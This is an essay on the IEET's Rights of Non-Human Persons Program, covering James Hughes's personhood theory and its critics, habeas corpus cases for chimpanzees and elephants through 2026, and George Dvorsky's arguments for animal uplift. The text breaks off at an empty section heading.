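# The IEET's Rights of Non-Human Persons Program and personhood for artificial minds

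## What was the program, and what did it think makes a being a person?

The Rights of Non-Human Persons Program was a project of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an American think tank. Its members argued that some animals, including great apes, dolphins and elephants, are persons and should have some of the same basic rights as humans. The IEET opened the program in February 2011 and put George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist and bioethicist, in charge. Most of the theory came from James Hughes, a sociologist and the institute's executive director, who had been arguing since at least 2002 that a being's rights should depend on its mind, not its species.

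### The institute and its politics

Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the IEET in 2004. Both were prominent transhumanists, who wanted people to be free to use technology to live longer and exceed ordinary human abilities. Hughes belonged to the left of the movement. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) complained that most of his fellow transhumanists were libertarians with little to say about inequality. He wanted governments to regulate enhancement technologies for safety and to pay for them through public health insurance.

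He also predicted a new political divide, which he called biopolitics, between people who think all intelligent "persons" deserve rights, human or not, and people who think only humans can have them. He didn't support the whole animal rights movement, because he wanted citizenship for all intelligent life rather than rights for all life. On those grounds he backed the Great Ape Project, a campaign to extend basic human protections to apes. He published the program's main idea about eight years before the program existed.

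### The 2011 announcement

The IEET (2011) announced the program on 11 February 2011. It was part of a broader program called Rights of the Person, which Kristi Scott managed. Scott described the new program as the next step in a long history of including marginalized groups.

In its mission statement, the IEET named great apes, cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises), elephants and parrots. It credited them with traits typical of a person, "like self-awareness, intentionality, creativity, symbolic communication, and many others". It claimed for them a right to live in liberty, without undue confinement, slavery, torture, experimentation or "the threat of unnatural death". It said they should live in their natural habitats where possible, and otherwise in the best captivity available, such as a sanctuary. The IEET called these "human-level rights", though they leave out some rights that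 humans have, such as the right to vote. Nearly all of them require humans only to refrain from doing something.

The program had four aims:

- to refine the definition of personhood and work out which criteria are enough to recognise a non-human person
- to support research in neuroscience on the mental processes behind personhood
- to persuade the public that some animals are persons
- to produce evidence and arguments that like-minded groups could use

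Dvorsky said at the launch that some animals clearly met the criteria for personhood, even though the first task on the program's list was to find out what the criteria were. The list did not include going to court, which other groups did.

It is unclear when the program ended, and the IEET doesn't appear to have announced an end date. The institute was still working on the subject in December 2013, when it co-hosted a conference on personhood at Yale. In 2016 it partnered with the University of Massachusetts Boston to study human enhancement and the effects of AI on work and democracy, and its research has since moved away from the older programs.

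### Moral persons and legal persons

At the launch, Dvorsky said that some animals "meet the criteria of legal personhood". This conflates moral and legal personhood. A person in the moral sense is a being whose mental capacities, such as self-awareness and the ability to plan for its own future, give it a claim to basic rights. A legal person is anything that courts and legislatures treat as able to hold rights, including companies, which have no minds.

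Riddle (2014), in *Evolving Notions of Nonhuman Personhood*, published in the IEET's journal, describes legal standing as a social choice. Lawmakers can withhold it from beings who are obviously persons in the moral sense. Scientific American's *Nonhuman Personhood Rights (and Wrongs)* gives the example of an 1894 case in which the US Supreme Court let a state decide whether "person", in a statute about practising law, covered women. The court could rule this way without doubting that women were self-aware.

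Riddle gives the example of Matthew Hiasl Pan, a chimpanzee whom dealers took from Sierra Leone in 1982 and who ended up in an Austrian shelter. In 2007, when the shelter was close to bankruptcy, his human friends tried to set up a fund for his care. The Austrian courts found that he was an asset of the shelter, so he could not receive money or have a guardian receive it for him. An appeal to the European Court of Human Rights failed. So if the IEET was right about chimpanzee minds, it had established a moral point but still had to persuade judges or legislators to act on it.

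### Hughes's theory

Hughes (2004) set out the moral side most compactly in a magazine essay, *Humanism for Personhood, and against Human-Racism*. He begins by claiming that the valuable thing in human life is the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience, which he calls personhood. In his view, sex, race and genes have no value of this kind.

Hughes then borrows a definition from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, for whom a person is a thinking being with reason that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". On this definition, a person needs reason, self-awareness, and some grasp of being the same individual over time, but not a human body. "Human" and "person" are therefore different categories that mostly overlap. Hughes thinks fetuses and the brain-dead are human but not persons. He also takes seriously the idea that apes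 and cetaceans are persons, and he wants rights for every person, "ape, human, posthuman or machine".

Hughes calls the opposing view "human-racism". He mainly criticized the bioethicists George Annas and Lori Andrews, who had proposed a treaty to make inheritable genetic changes a crime against humanity, arguing that human rights depend on belonging to the species. Hughes repeatedly asked which genes were supposed to matter. Hughes (2006) asked whether an unusually hairy human should lose their place in society. *Beyond The Human Race* (2010) added that humans share most of their genetic code with other species and that their ancestors interbred with Neanderthals.

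These are decent arguments against a genetic definition of who has rights. They are weaker against someone who thinks humanity matters for another reason, for example because it is safer to give rights to every human than to make people pass a test for them.

The comparison with racism is also complicated. In Hughes's account, defenders of slavery and opponents of votes for women said that Africans and women lacked the capacities of white men, and the humanists replied that they had the same capacities. This history fits his argument because it makes mental capacity what mattered all along. But it also makes equality seem to depend on the result of a test, and many people who oppose racism would not want to describe it that way.

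Hughes developed the theory in his book *Citizen Cyborg*, published later in 2004. In *Review of Citizen Cyborg*, a mostly friendly review for the American Journal of Bioethics, Linda MacDonald Glenn (2005) reports that he made self-awareness the minimum requirement for personhood and quotes his claim that "things that are not citizens are necessarily property". On his view, embryos and the brain-dead are property, and fetuses are "sentient property", meaning property that can have experiences that feel good or bad. Glenn thought this division between citizens and property was too crude. She pointed out that lawyers already work with categories in between, and that at least one court had treated frozen embryos as "quasi-property".

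### From a mouse to a licensed driver

Hughes explains the scheme most clearly in an interview he gave while the program was running, *J. Hughes on democratic transhumanism, personhood, and AI* (Dvorsky, 2012). He describes persons as self-aware beings with interests that they pursue over time through conscious life plans. He calls personhood a threshold, with levels of rights both below and above it.

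Hughes puts most animals, presumably including mice, below the threshold. In his view, society has no duty to treat a mouse as having a right to life, but people do have a duty to minimize its pain because it can feel pain. A laboratory may therefore kill a mouse painlessly but may not hurt it needlessly.

Hughes says people at the IEET generally believed that apes, by contrast, meet the threshold. Riddle lists evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, solve problems and keep track of their own thinking. By that standard, killing a chimpanzee painlessly would still violate its right to go on living.

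A seven-year-old child also has the right to life. She can't drive or prescribe medicine, because society reserves those rights for people who have reached a certain age and passed the required training and tests. Meanwhile, the adults who have custody of her must protect her and raise her towards the fullest rights she can attain. A licensed driver has all the child's rights, plus a permission she earned. If a court takes away her licence, her right to life doesn't change.

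The mouse example raises a problem for the theory. In *Humanism for personhood*, the IEET website's version of the 2004 essay, Hughes writes that "Only persons have interests". Taken literally, this would mean that a mouse has no interest in avoiding pain, which makes it hard to see why anyone should spare it pain. The 2012 version makes more sense, but it requires that the mouse have at least one interest.

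Dvorsky preferred to talk about a spectrum. On the IEET website in May 2011, he answered animal rights critics who had objected that the program would replace one hierarchy with another, leave most sentient animals as property and even encourage more experiments on them. He accepted the hierarchy, saying that animals differ in how much they can suffer and in how sophisticated their minds are. The program was starting with the strongest cases, he said, because other strategies had failed. He denied that it would become acceptable to experiment on animals outside the list, and he expected the list to grow.

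Personhood can be a spectrum and still have a threshold if someone picks the point where rights begin. In *Parsing Perinatal Personhood*, Kyle Munkittrick (2009), who ran another IEET program, described a scale from the animal rights lawyer Steven Wise. On it, a creature that only reacts to stimuli scores 0.0, a five-year-old child about 0.8, and a rational adult human 1.0. Wise put "limited personhood" at 0.7, and Munkittrick thought that Alex, a grey parrot famous for its intelligence, would score above that. Anyone who uses this threshold has to explain why it should be 0.7, and why an animal at 0.69 should have no rights.

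Adding more traits doesn't obviously help. In io9's *When does an animal count as a person?* (2012), Dvorsky discussed what he thought was one of the better attempts at a definition, a list of fifteen attributes by the theologian and bioethicist Joseph Fletcher. The list includes self-control, a sense of past and future, concern for others and curiosity. An animal could easily have some of these and lack the rest. Hughes admits that the concept of personhood is vague, according to a New Atlantis reviewer who disliked the politics of his book *Citizen Cyborg*.

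### Does the theory protect infants?

Wesley J. Smith, a conservative American lawyer who later also attacked the IEET's animal program, reviewed *Citizen Cyborg* in January 2005 for Betterhumans, a website where Hughes had a column. Smith argued that personhood theory ends universal human rights, because once some humans are persons and others are something less, nobody has rights simply for being human, and whoever holds power decides who qualifies. He compared Hughes's categories to the way slaveholders dehumanised African Americans.

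The first part of this is accurate, and Hughes wouldn't deny it, since he says outright that some humans are not persons. He could answer the part about power by saying that slaveholders were wrong about the capacities of the people they enslaved, and that applying his criteria honestly would have freed them. But people don't always apply criteria honestly. Glenn, who was not hostile to the book, objected that self-awareness is subjective and that nobody can verify it objectively. That makes it easier to abuse as a test than whether somebody is human, though the species rule also leaves plenty to argue about, as the disputes over embryos and brain death show.

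Smith's most serious charge was about babies. He wrote that Hughes reduces embryos, fetuses, "presumably infants" and people with profound cognitive disabilities to property or sentient property. The part about infants was Smith's own inference, as "presumably" indicates. He reasoned that babies aren't self-aware and so aren't persons, which means the theory would presumably permit infanticide. His claim about disability was too sweeping, because it applies only to people who aren't self-aware. Someone with a cognitive disability who is self-aware is above Hughes's threshold.

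The inference about infants looks much stronger, because a supporter of the theory also made it. Munkittrick's friend Tyler, who had recently become a father, asked him whether his baby son Colin counted as a person. Munkittrick checked a chart in Hughes's book and found that it left out newborns, so he supplied his own answer. Colin would be "sentient property" until he became self-aware, and after that a person and a "disabled citizen". Munkittrick thought this protected Colin well enough, because his parents would own him and look after him, and the state would step in if they were cruel, since even sentient property has a right not to suffer. But neither protection gives Colin his own right to life, so nothing in Munkittrick's account rules out a painless death if his parents agreed to it.

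In the 2012 interview, Hughes said that children have "basic personhood rights". A seven-year-old meets his criteria, but a newborn doesn't, since it has no life plans and probably no idea of itself as a lasting individual. Hughes didn't say whether he meant newborns, though there are a few ways he might have tried to include them.

If Hughes counted babies as persons because they will become self-aware, the same reasoning would cover most fetuses, which he calls "pre-persons" whose claims give way to those of existing persons. Riddle quotes a definition by the philosopher Charles Taylor that offers another way to include babies. For Taylor, a person must be the kind of being that is in principle capable of having a sense of self and making life plans, however damaged those capacities are in practice. Babies easily meet this definition, but they do so because they are human, which makes species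 matter again after Hughes has worked hard to exclude it.

The option that least damages the theory is probably for legislators to make every baby a legal person at birth, on the grounds that birth is a clear line and mistakes about infants would be terrible. Nothing Hughes wrote forbids this. But a newborn's right to life would then come from a policy that later legislators could change, while an adult chimpanzee's would come from its own mind. Smith's readers would find that just as alarming, and his reading of the theory seems right on this point.

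The problem extends beyond Hughes. John Shook, a philosopher whom Dvorsky interviewed for io9, argued that a good definition of personhood has to include every human and exclude most animals, and that no list of capacities can do both. He said, "If newborn babies are in, then gophers are in," and that including comatose humans would let in frogs. Shook supported laws against cruelty to animals, but thought compassion was enough to justify them without calling animals persons. Lori Marino, a neuroscientist, worked with the Nonhuman Rights Project, a separate group that seeks legal rights for animals. She replied in the same article that cruelty laws leave animals as property and reflect human concerns more than those of the victims. That is a reason to want something stronger than welfare law, but it doesn't answer Shook's point about definitions, except perhaps in Marino's own case, since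 she personally regards every animal with a brain as a person.

### Agar's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Agar raised a different objection to the theory in his book *Humanity's End*. He was worried about ordinary humans who might one day live alongside posthumans, people whom technology has made far more capable. Hughes's answer was that if society bases rights on personhood, posthumans will have a duty to respect ordinary humans, much as people today have a duty to respect the disabled. According to John Danaher's blog post *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), which shares its title with Hughes's book, Agar sets aside whether this morality is correct and asks whether posthumans would live by it. Moral ideals often change long before behaviour does, as when slavery continued well after thinkers had demolished the case for it.

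In a second post, Danaher discusses two moral theories that posthumans might adopt. One is contractualism, on which moral rules are the terms that self-interested people would agree to. Humans tend to reach fairly equal terms with each other because they have roughly equal power to obstruct each other, which would not be true of humans and posthumans. Agar compares this to how people treat working dogs. People give guide dogs and police dogs food, shelter and affection in return for their cooperation, without thinking that the dogs have earned equal rights. Posthumans could treat useful humans the same way.

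The other theory is consequentialism, which judges actions by their overall results. Even Peter Singer, a consequentialist famous for defending animals, accepts that some experiments on them may be justified when the benefits are large enough. A posthuman who reasoned like Singer might accept some experiments on humans.

Agar concludes that the mere possibility of such outcomes justifies restricting radical enhancement. Danaher is more cautious, but he finds Hughes naive, if Agar represents Hughes fairly. Hughes has a partial reply to the consequentialist case. In his theory, beings that cross the threshold of personhood have rights, and the usual point of a right is that others can't trade it away for a larger total benefit. But this only helps if posthumans accept his theory, and Agar doubts they would. Hughes's scheme also has levels of rights above personhood. He uses them for things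 like driving licences, but a much more intelligent being could claim a few extra levels and treat ordinary adults as Hughes treats children.

Apes and dolphins are already in the position that Agar fears for humans. Humans are the stronger party, and the program was asking them to give up zoos, marine parks and animal experiments because of an argument about minds. Riddle came to a similar view without appealing to posthumans. She argued that people can accept all the evidence about an animal's mind and still treat it as before when changing would mean giving something up. Her example was elephants. Hardly anyone disputes that they are intelligent and social, but zoos and private owners still keep some of them alone and in chains.

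## What did the program do for apes and dolphins, and did the law follow?

The program mostly published articles, tried to win people over and organised a conference. It doesn't appear to have brought any lawsuits. It took most of the animals on its list, and most of the rights it claimed for them, from earlier campaigns.

### The earlier campaigns

In 1993 Paola Cavalieri and the philosopher Peter Singer published *The Great Ape Project*, a book of essays that launched the campaign of the same name. All the contributors signed a declaration asking for chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans to join humans in a "community of equals", whose members would have rights to life, liberty and protection from severe pain.

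In *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project*, Cavalieri recalls that several contributors to the project's book stressed that humans share 98.4% of their DNA with chimpanzees. Cavalieri accepts that kinship has no direct ethical implications, though it weakens the idea of a sharp line between humans and apes. The more important claim was that apes have the mental capacities people value in each other. One essay described Chantek, an orangutan who had learned sign language and would sign "dirty", his word for needing the toilet, when he really wanted to play with the bathroom dryer. The contributors also drew on Locke's definition of a person, as Hughes did about a decade later.

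The cetacean campaign was newer. On 22 May 2010 a group in Helsinki agreed a declaration of rights for whales and dolphins, which a reader later pasted under the IEET's launch announcement. It includes rights to life, to free movement and not to suffer "the disruption of their cultures". It also rules out owning cetaceans or keeping them in captivity, whereas the IEET accepted sanctuaries for animals that couldn't live in the wild.

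Supporters took a declaration of cetacean rights to a major American science meeting in Vancouver in 2012. According to Scientific American, the ethicist Thomas White argued for it by saying that dolphins are self-aware and have complex social and emotional lives, so they should be "beyond use" by humans. They wouldn't vote or sit on juries, but governments would have to protect them from slaughter and abuse.

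The older campaigns seem to have already claimed every right in the program's mission statement except an explicit ban on experiments. The program's own contribution was to put apes and cetaceans on one list, add elephants and parrots, and connect them all to a theory that also covered posthumans and machines.

### Did India make dolphins persons?

In 2013 news spread that India had declared dolphins to be persons. Dvorsky wrote more cautiously in io9's *Peter Singer and David Brin to speak at animal personhood conference* that India had "at least in principle" named dolphins as persons and had banned them from aquatic theme parks. He also linked to another io9 article whose title denied that India had given dolphins the status of humans.

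The denial was right. India's zoo regulator had told states not to allow dolphin parks, noting in its explanation that some scientists thought dolphins should count as non-human persons. That didn't give dolphins legal rights or let anyone sue on their behalf. The ban was an ordinary regulation, but it still protected dolphins from a kind of captivity the program opposed.

### Extending rights in stages

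Some animal rights critics feared a new hierarchy that would leave most animals as property and open to more experiments. In May 2011, Dvorsky replied on the IEET website that rights have to come in stages. The program would first get people to accept the idea of a non-human person and win protection for a few species, then extend legal protections to "more and more animals". He called this a "baby-steps approach" and said that other animal rights strategies had "utterly and completely failed".

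Dvorsky's point about experiments was logically correct, because giving a chimpanzee rights takes nothing away from a rat. But the critics may have been predicting that a laboratory that can no longer use chimpanzees might buy monkeys instead, and Dvorsky didn't address that possibility.

His answer on property is weaker because it mixes a tactic with a principle, and the critics seem to have been right on this point. If the list is only a tactic, chickens could be added later. But Dvorsky also said the listed animals deserve special protection because they are more prone to "emotional and existential distress". On that principle, and on Hughes's theory, an animal below the threshold stays there unless scientists find its mind is more sophisticated than they thought. Dvorsky said every creature capable of suffering must have protection, but he didn't say whether people could still own it.

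His claim that everything else had failed was also too strong, as India's ban showed two years later.

### The Yale conference

The program's main event was Personhood Beyond the Human, a conference at Yale University from 6 to 8 December 2013. The IEET organised it with Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, Animal Ethics Group, and Technology and Ethics Group. The Nonhuman Rights Project endorsed the conference, and the group's founder, the lawyer Steven Wise, gave a keynote.

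Singer gave the opening address, "Who is a person? A Non-Speciesist Answer". According to Dvorsky's report for the IEET, Singer said that animals are ends in themselves "because their suffering matters". This basis differs from Hughes's because it includes mice, which can suffer.

The neuroscientist Lori Marino presented the evidence on chimpanzees, holding up a stack of scientists' sworn statements, as thick as a phone book, that the Nonhuman Rights Project was using in court. The scientists said that chimpanzees have a sense of self, are aware of others, solve complex problems, and can remember the past and imagine the future. Marino said her group had no bias towards chimpanzees, and called them the "lowest hanging fruit" because the evidence about them was so good.

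The philosopher Lori Gruen told the audience that "there can't be scientific proof that personhood exists in great apes", because personhood is a normative concept. Even if a scientist shows that a chimpanzee plans for tomorrow, someone still has to argue that this ability gives it a right to liberty. Hughes did argue for this, so Gruen's point doesn't refute him, but it limits what the program could gain from the neuroscience it wanted to support. Gruen thought the capacity to suffer mattered more than any special ability.

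Karen Davis, the president of United Poultry Concerns, an advocacy group for chickens, objected to ranking animals by their minds. She called her talk "The Provocative Elitism of 'Personhood'" (Davis, 2013, in *Personhood Beyond the Human*), and she told the story of Freddaflower, a hen who used to preen in front of a full-length mirror and, Davis believed, knew that she was looking at herself.

This is weak evidence, because a hen might preen in front of her reflection for other reasons, such as taking it for another hen. Davis had a better argument. She said that people shouldn't compare an adult animal's abilities with a human child's, because a hen has the mind of a competent mother and should be judged as one. Wise had made this kind of comparison when he pointed out that children have many rights but no responsibilities. His reason was practical, since judges would soon ask how a chimpanzee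 could have rights without duties.

Other speakers used different criteria. Robert C. Jones and Saskia Stucki favoured sentience, while Wynn Schwartz thought persons should have a capacity for ethics and aesthetics. Andrew Fenton borrowed an idea from the ethics of treating children and argued that animals can dissent from an experiment, so researchers shouldn't destroy their ability to do so. Samir Chopra spoke about artificial agents, and the novelist David Brin spoke about making animals more intelligent. The conference brought the program allies who disagreed about what a person is.

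### The Nonhuman Rights Project's argument

The Nonhuman Rights Project was separate from the IEET, as Dvorsky pointed out. Wise started it in 2007, about four years before the IEET opened its program. The project's lawyers use habeas corpus, a court procedure that lets someone held captive challenge their detention.

They first point out that a legal person doesn't have to be human, since companies are legal persons. They then argue that habeas corpus exists to protect autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life. Their favourite precedent is the English case of James Somerset, an enslaved man who won his freedom through habeas corpus in 1772, although no earlier ruling supported him. Finally, they use scientists' statements to show that a particular animal is autonomous, so its owner should have to justify its captivity in court. They want the owner to send the animal to a sanctuary rather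 than let it roam free.

This argument resembles the IEET's theory but is narrower. The lawyers ask for one right, bodily liberty, and need to show only that autonomy is sufficient for it. They don't have to claim that animals without autonomy have no rights, so their argument doesn't rule out rights for Davis's hens.

### The New York chimpanzees

The group filed its first cases on 2 December 2013, four days before the Yale conference. One was for Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage in a shed in Gloversville. The others were for Kiko, who lived on private property in Niagara Falls, and for Hercules and Leo, whom Stony Brook University was using in research on how animals move. The judges rejected all the cases, though one told Wise that he made "a very strong argument" and wished him luck.

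In December 2014 an appeals court ruled against Tommy, reasoning that rights come with duties and that a chimpanzee can't take on legal duties. Prall (2025), in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, points out that infants have no duties either, yet the law treats them as persons. The court could answer that humans in general accept duties, but then babies would get their rights from their species, and duties would add little to the argument. Infants are also a problem for Hughes's theory, for the opposite reason.

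In Kiko's case, another appeals court gave the more technical reason that habeas corpus is for ending confinement, not for moving someone to better confinement. Wise replied that the precedents behind this ruling all involved convicted prisoners. The ruling's reasoning is still a problem for his side, because nobody thinks a chimpanzee can simply be set free.

The case of Hercules and Leo got further. In April 2015 Justice Barbara Jaffe ordered the university to defend their captivity at a hearing. News outlets around the world took this to mean that she had recognised them as persons, and she had to cross out the words "writ of habeas corpus" on her order. In July she ruled against them because the decision about Tommy bound her. She agreed, though, that who counts as a person is a question of policy, not biology. The university then announced that it would stop experimenting on the pair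 anyway.

### Happy the elephant

New York's highest court refused to hear Tommy's and Kiko's cases in 2015, but it later agreed to hear one about Happy, an Asian elephant who had spent over four decades at the Bronx Zoo. Happy was a strong candidate by the IEET's standards because in 2005 she had become the first Asian elephant to pass the mirror test, which scientists use to look for signs of self-awareness.

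The court ruled against her five to two in June 2022. National Geographic reported that the majority said no one disputed "the impressive capabilities of elephants". But the majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and doesn't apply to an elephant, however intelligent, so better evidence about elephant minds would not have helped her.

The two dissenting judges thought Happy could use habeas corpus whether or not she was a legal person. Prall builds on this idea. He favours an account in which legal personhood is a bundle of separate things, such as basic rights, the ability to go to court and duties, so a court could recognise an animal's right to liberty first and leave personhood for later. He thinks advocates keep losing partly because they have worked with too simple an idea of personhood. He may be right, but a judge who believes habeas corpus is only for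 humans would probably reject the bundle account too.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

The Colorado Supreme Court reached a similar result in January 2025, ruling 6–0 that five African elephants at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo could not bring a claim. Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote in the opinion, quoted in ABA Journal's *Animal Law*, that the case "boils down to whether an elephant is a person" and did not depend on the court's regard for elephants.

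The Michigan Court of Appeals gave fuller reasons in October 2025, when it ruled against a group of chimpanzees in a zoo. Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case* quotes the judges' view that persons give up part of their natural liberty in return for living under the community's laws, which chimpanzees can't do. The judges also refused to make an exception for intelligent animals because it would have "no natural stopping point", adding that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked.

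That is a problem for Dvorsky's plan to proceed in stages. He tried to reassure animal rights advocates by promising that the list would keep growing, but these judges were worried about a growing list. The IEET's theory does set a limit, the threshold of self-awareness. But the more firmly its supporters defend that threshold in court, the less they can promise people like Davis.

The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2026 (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). Justice Elizabeth Welch, who would have heard it, cited evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn" (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*).

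In January 2026, a Pennsylvania judge issued an order about five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. Holt (2026), writing for the Nonhuman Rights Project in *Judge Issues Pennsylvania's First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals*, called it historic. But the order mainly set a date to hear the zoo's request to dismiss the case. The zoo argued that animals are property under state law and that only humans have a right to bodily liberty. The court dismissed the case on 12 February, and the Nonhuman Rights Project (2026) said it would appeal.

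The most important case still open concerns Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants who have lived at the Honolulu Zoo since 1982 and 1992 respectively. A state appeals court ruled in January 2026 that elephants are not "persons" under Hawaii's habeas corpus statute. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review that decision and heard arguments on 9 November.

The elephants' lawyer asked the court to declare Mari and Vaigai eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). This was a fairly modest request, but the city's lawyer called it "a sweeping pronouncement that fundamentally alters our laws regarding animal welfare" (blooloop, 2026, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

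Outside the courts, indigenous leaders from New Zealand, Tahiti and the Cook Islands have signed a treaty that recognises whales as legal persons, according to Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice*.

### How much of this was the program's doing?

The program deserves credit for the Yale conference, which gave Wise and Marino an audience the week of their first lawsuits. Dvorsky also covered the cause for io9, which may have reached people who don't read law reviews. This probably helped publicize the cause, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

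It is much harder to credit the program with the lawsuits. Wise's group was older, hired its own lawyers and collected its own scientific evidence, and Wise had published a book on legal rights for animals in 2000. The program had promised to produce evidence and arguments for like-minded groups, but the court rulings don't rely on anything distinctive to the IEET. For the same reason, blaming the program for the defeats would be unfair.

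## Should humans make animals more intelligent?

Dvorsky wanted humans to protect some animals and also to uplift them, which means using biotechnology to give them greater intelligence and other capacities. The idea is best known from David Brin's novels, in which apes and dolphins sit on governing councils alongside humans. In Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, Brin describes uplift as genetically altering a species until it reaches human intelligence. Dvorsky's definition could also cover smaller improvements.

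The experiments that supporters point to are modest. In 2012 scientists briefly improved the thinking of rhesus monkeys with a brain implant, and io9's *Should we upgrade the intelligence of animals?* announced the dawn of "the animal uplift era". In the same article, Brin pointed out that the implant only bypassed a specific impairment cocaine had caused in one part of the brain. In *Will we uplift other species to sapience?*, Brin (2014) was more excited about mice that learned faster after scientists gave them a human version of a gene linked to speech.

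Greater intelligence may also have physical drawbacks. Policy Horizons Canada's *Uplift and the ‘grey ceiling’* (2019) describes guppies that researchers bred to have bigger brains. The fish did better on cognitive tests, but they had smaller guts, stored less fat and produced fewer offspring.

### Culture first, then biology

Dvorsky made his main case in *All Together Now*, a monograph he wrote for the IEET in 2006, five years before the program began. He starts with cultural uplift, in which one group passes its knowledge and way of life to another without altering anyone's body. His main example is the European colonisation of the Americas. He calls it traumatic and admits that the colonisers forced some indigenous people into English schools. But he thinks very few people today would choose to go back to a "Stone Age way of life", and he treats such episodes as precursors to the uplift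 of animals.

This is a strange example for a supporter of uplift to choose, because it shows how badly things can go when a powerful group decides what is good for a weaker one. It also puts indigenous people in the place of the animals, which is how many colonisers saw them.

Dvorsky's happier example is the Nukak Maku, a nomadic people in Colombia. In May 2006, nearly 80 of them left the jungle and asked to join the "White Family". One said they "could not be happier", and they listed pots, matches, soap and eggs among the things they liked. Dvorsky warned that it was too early to tell whether the move had succeeded. Unlike dolphins, though, the Nukak could ask to join and say what they thought of their new life.

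He then describes an experiment from 2005, when the Great Ape Trust in Iowa moved eight bonobos into an 18-room house with a kitchen and snack vending machines. The bonobos could watch the front door on a camera and decide who came in. They communicated using a voice synthesizer and touchscreens with more than 250 symbols. One 25-year-old bonobo could answer questions at about the level of a three-year-old child.

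Thomas Suddendorf, an experimental psychologist, doubted that the bonobos would get much further. He said they couldn't think about abstract ideas such as past or future, couldn't grasp syntax and had not shown that they actively teach each other. Dvorsky took this to mean that the apes would need biological changes as well as culture.

Suddendorf's doubts are a problem for the program's theory, because Hughes thinks persons have conscious life plans, and an animal that can't think about the future can't have one. Suddendorf may have been too pessimistic, since the scientists who later gave evidence for the Nonhuman Rights Project said chimpanzees can imagine the future. But the less an ape can already do, the weaker the case for calling it a person, however much it might gain from enhancement.

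### The argument from Rawls

Dvorsky's moral argument relies on the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He called this imaginary situation the original position, and said people in it choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". He thought they would be cautious and choose rules that protect whoever turned out to be worst off. They would care about primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which any rational person would want regardless of their plans.

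Dvorsky extends this to animals in four steps:

1. Species is a matter of luck, just as class and talent are, so the veil should hide it too. Animals have lost what he calls the "species lottery".
2. Apes and other animals with sophisticated minds are persons, so they belong in society, where they are among the worst off.
3. Once uplift technology exists, society can distribute intelligence, which makes it a primary good that society owes to its members fairly.
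4. People who might turn out to be apes or dolphins would want a rule that gives animals a share, so withholding it would be unjust.

The third step has some merit. Rawls counted intelligence as a natural good, which people want but society can't directly distribute, and biotechnology might make it possible to distribute. Dvorsky also thought it would be hypocritical for humans to enhance only themselves. *Should we enhance animals?* (2009), in the Journal of Medical Ethics, similarly argues, without relying on Rawls, that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals.

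Dvorsky uses the original position again to deal with consent. Nobody can explain uplift to a dolphin, so he thinks humans have to work out what it would agree to, as they do for young children. He says a rational chooser would dread being born as an ape, elephant or dolphin in an advanced human civilisation, and would want uplift to be available. He concludes that "humanity can assume that it has the consent of sapient nonhumans". As a less abstract alternative, he proposes "uplift sampling", which means enhancing a few individuals and asking them whether it was a good idea.

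His last argument is about abuse. He feared that someone would engineer animals to do manual labour, dangerous jobs or sex work without being able to see that the work was demeaning. He called these creatures "happy slaves" and thought legal personhood was the surest way to prevent them.

The danger is real, and people who oppose uplift altogether could agree with him about it. But personhood would not protect these creatures as well as he hoped, because an engineer could deliberately leave out the self-awareness that Hughes's theory requires. The creature would then be property. It would still have a right not to suffer, but its makers could respect that right by ensuring it never minded anything. Dvorsky also wanted a law against modifications that limit an animal's mind, which would do more to prevent this. Machines designed to want to serve raise a similar problem.

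### Does the original position work for animals?

Rawls didn't intend his theory for animals. He thought people owe justice to beings that can have an idea of the good and a sense of justice. The philosopher Mark Rowlands has also used the veil of ignorance to argue for animal rights. Svolba (2016), in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?*, objects that Rowlands's argument needs a non-standard interpretation of the veil. Dvorsky's argument also needs a non-standard interpretation.

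It doesn't matter much that a real chimpanzee couldn't take part in the original position, because the position is imaginary. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* suggests including representatives of all sentient beings, and points out that young children already receive equal consideration before they can make moral choices. Someone could represent a chimpanzee in the same way as a baby.

Deciding which animals to include is a harder problem. If every sentient being counts, a chooser could turn out to be a hen, and a cautious chooser would probably want to abolish factory farms long before making dolphins more intelligent. Dvorsky includes only "sapient" animals. But then the choosers know they will have sophisticated minds, which is the sort of luck the veil should hide.

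Dvorsky also says the choosers would follow the maximin rule, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks the worst outcome is being an ordinary ape among advanced humans, but uplift research could produce a worse one, an ape whose enhancement went wrong. By his own rule, the choosers should probably reject uplift until it is very safe. He did want "safe, monitored and humane conditions", but some animals would still have to be the first test subjects.

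Even if the choosers approved, that would only show that uplift is a fair policy. No actual ape would have consented. Dvorsky republished most of the argument on the IEET website in *The Ethics of Animal Enhancement* (2011), while he was running the program, and several readers objected to this part. One said the comparison with children fails because children have parents who give consent and are responsible if the procedure goes badly. Another thought sampling would be abhorrent unless scientists could also "downlift" an animal that didn't like the result.

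Another problem with sampling is that the animal that answers might not be the same one that scientists changed. In 2006 Dvorsky accepted that an uplifted animal would be practically "a new person", though he thought its memories would link it to its old self, much as memories link an adult to the child they were. If an uplifted chimpanzee said it was glad, that would be good evidence that its new life was worth living, but much weaker evidence that the original chimpanzee had wanted to change.

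### Is a chimpanzee missing anything?

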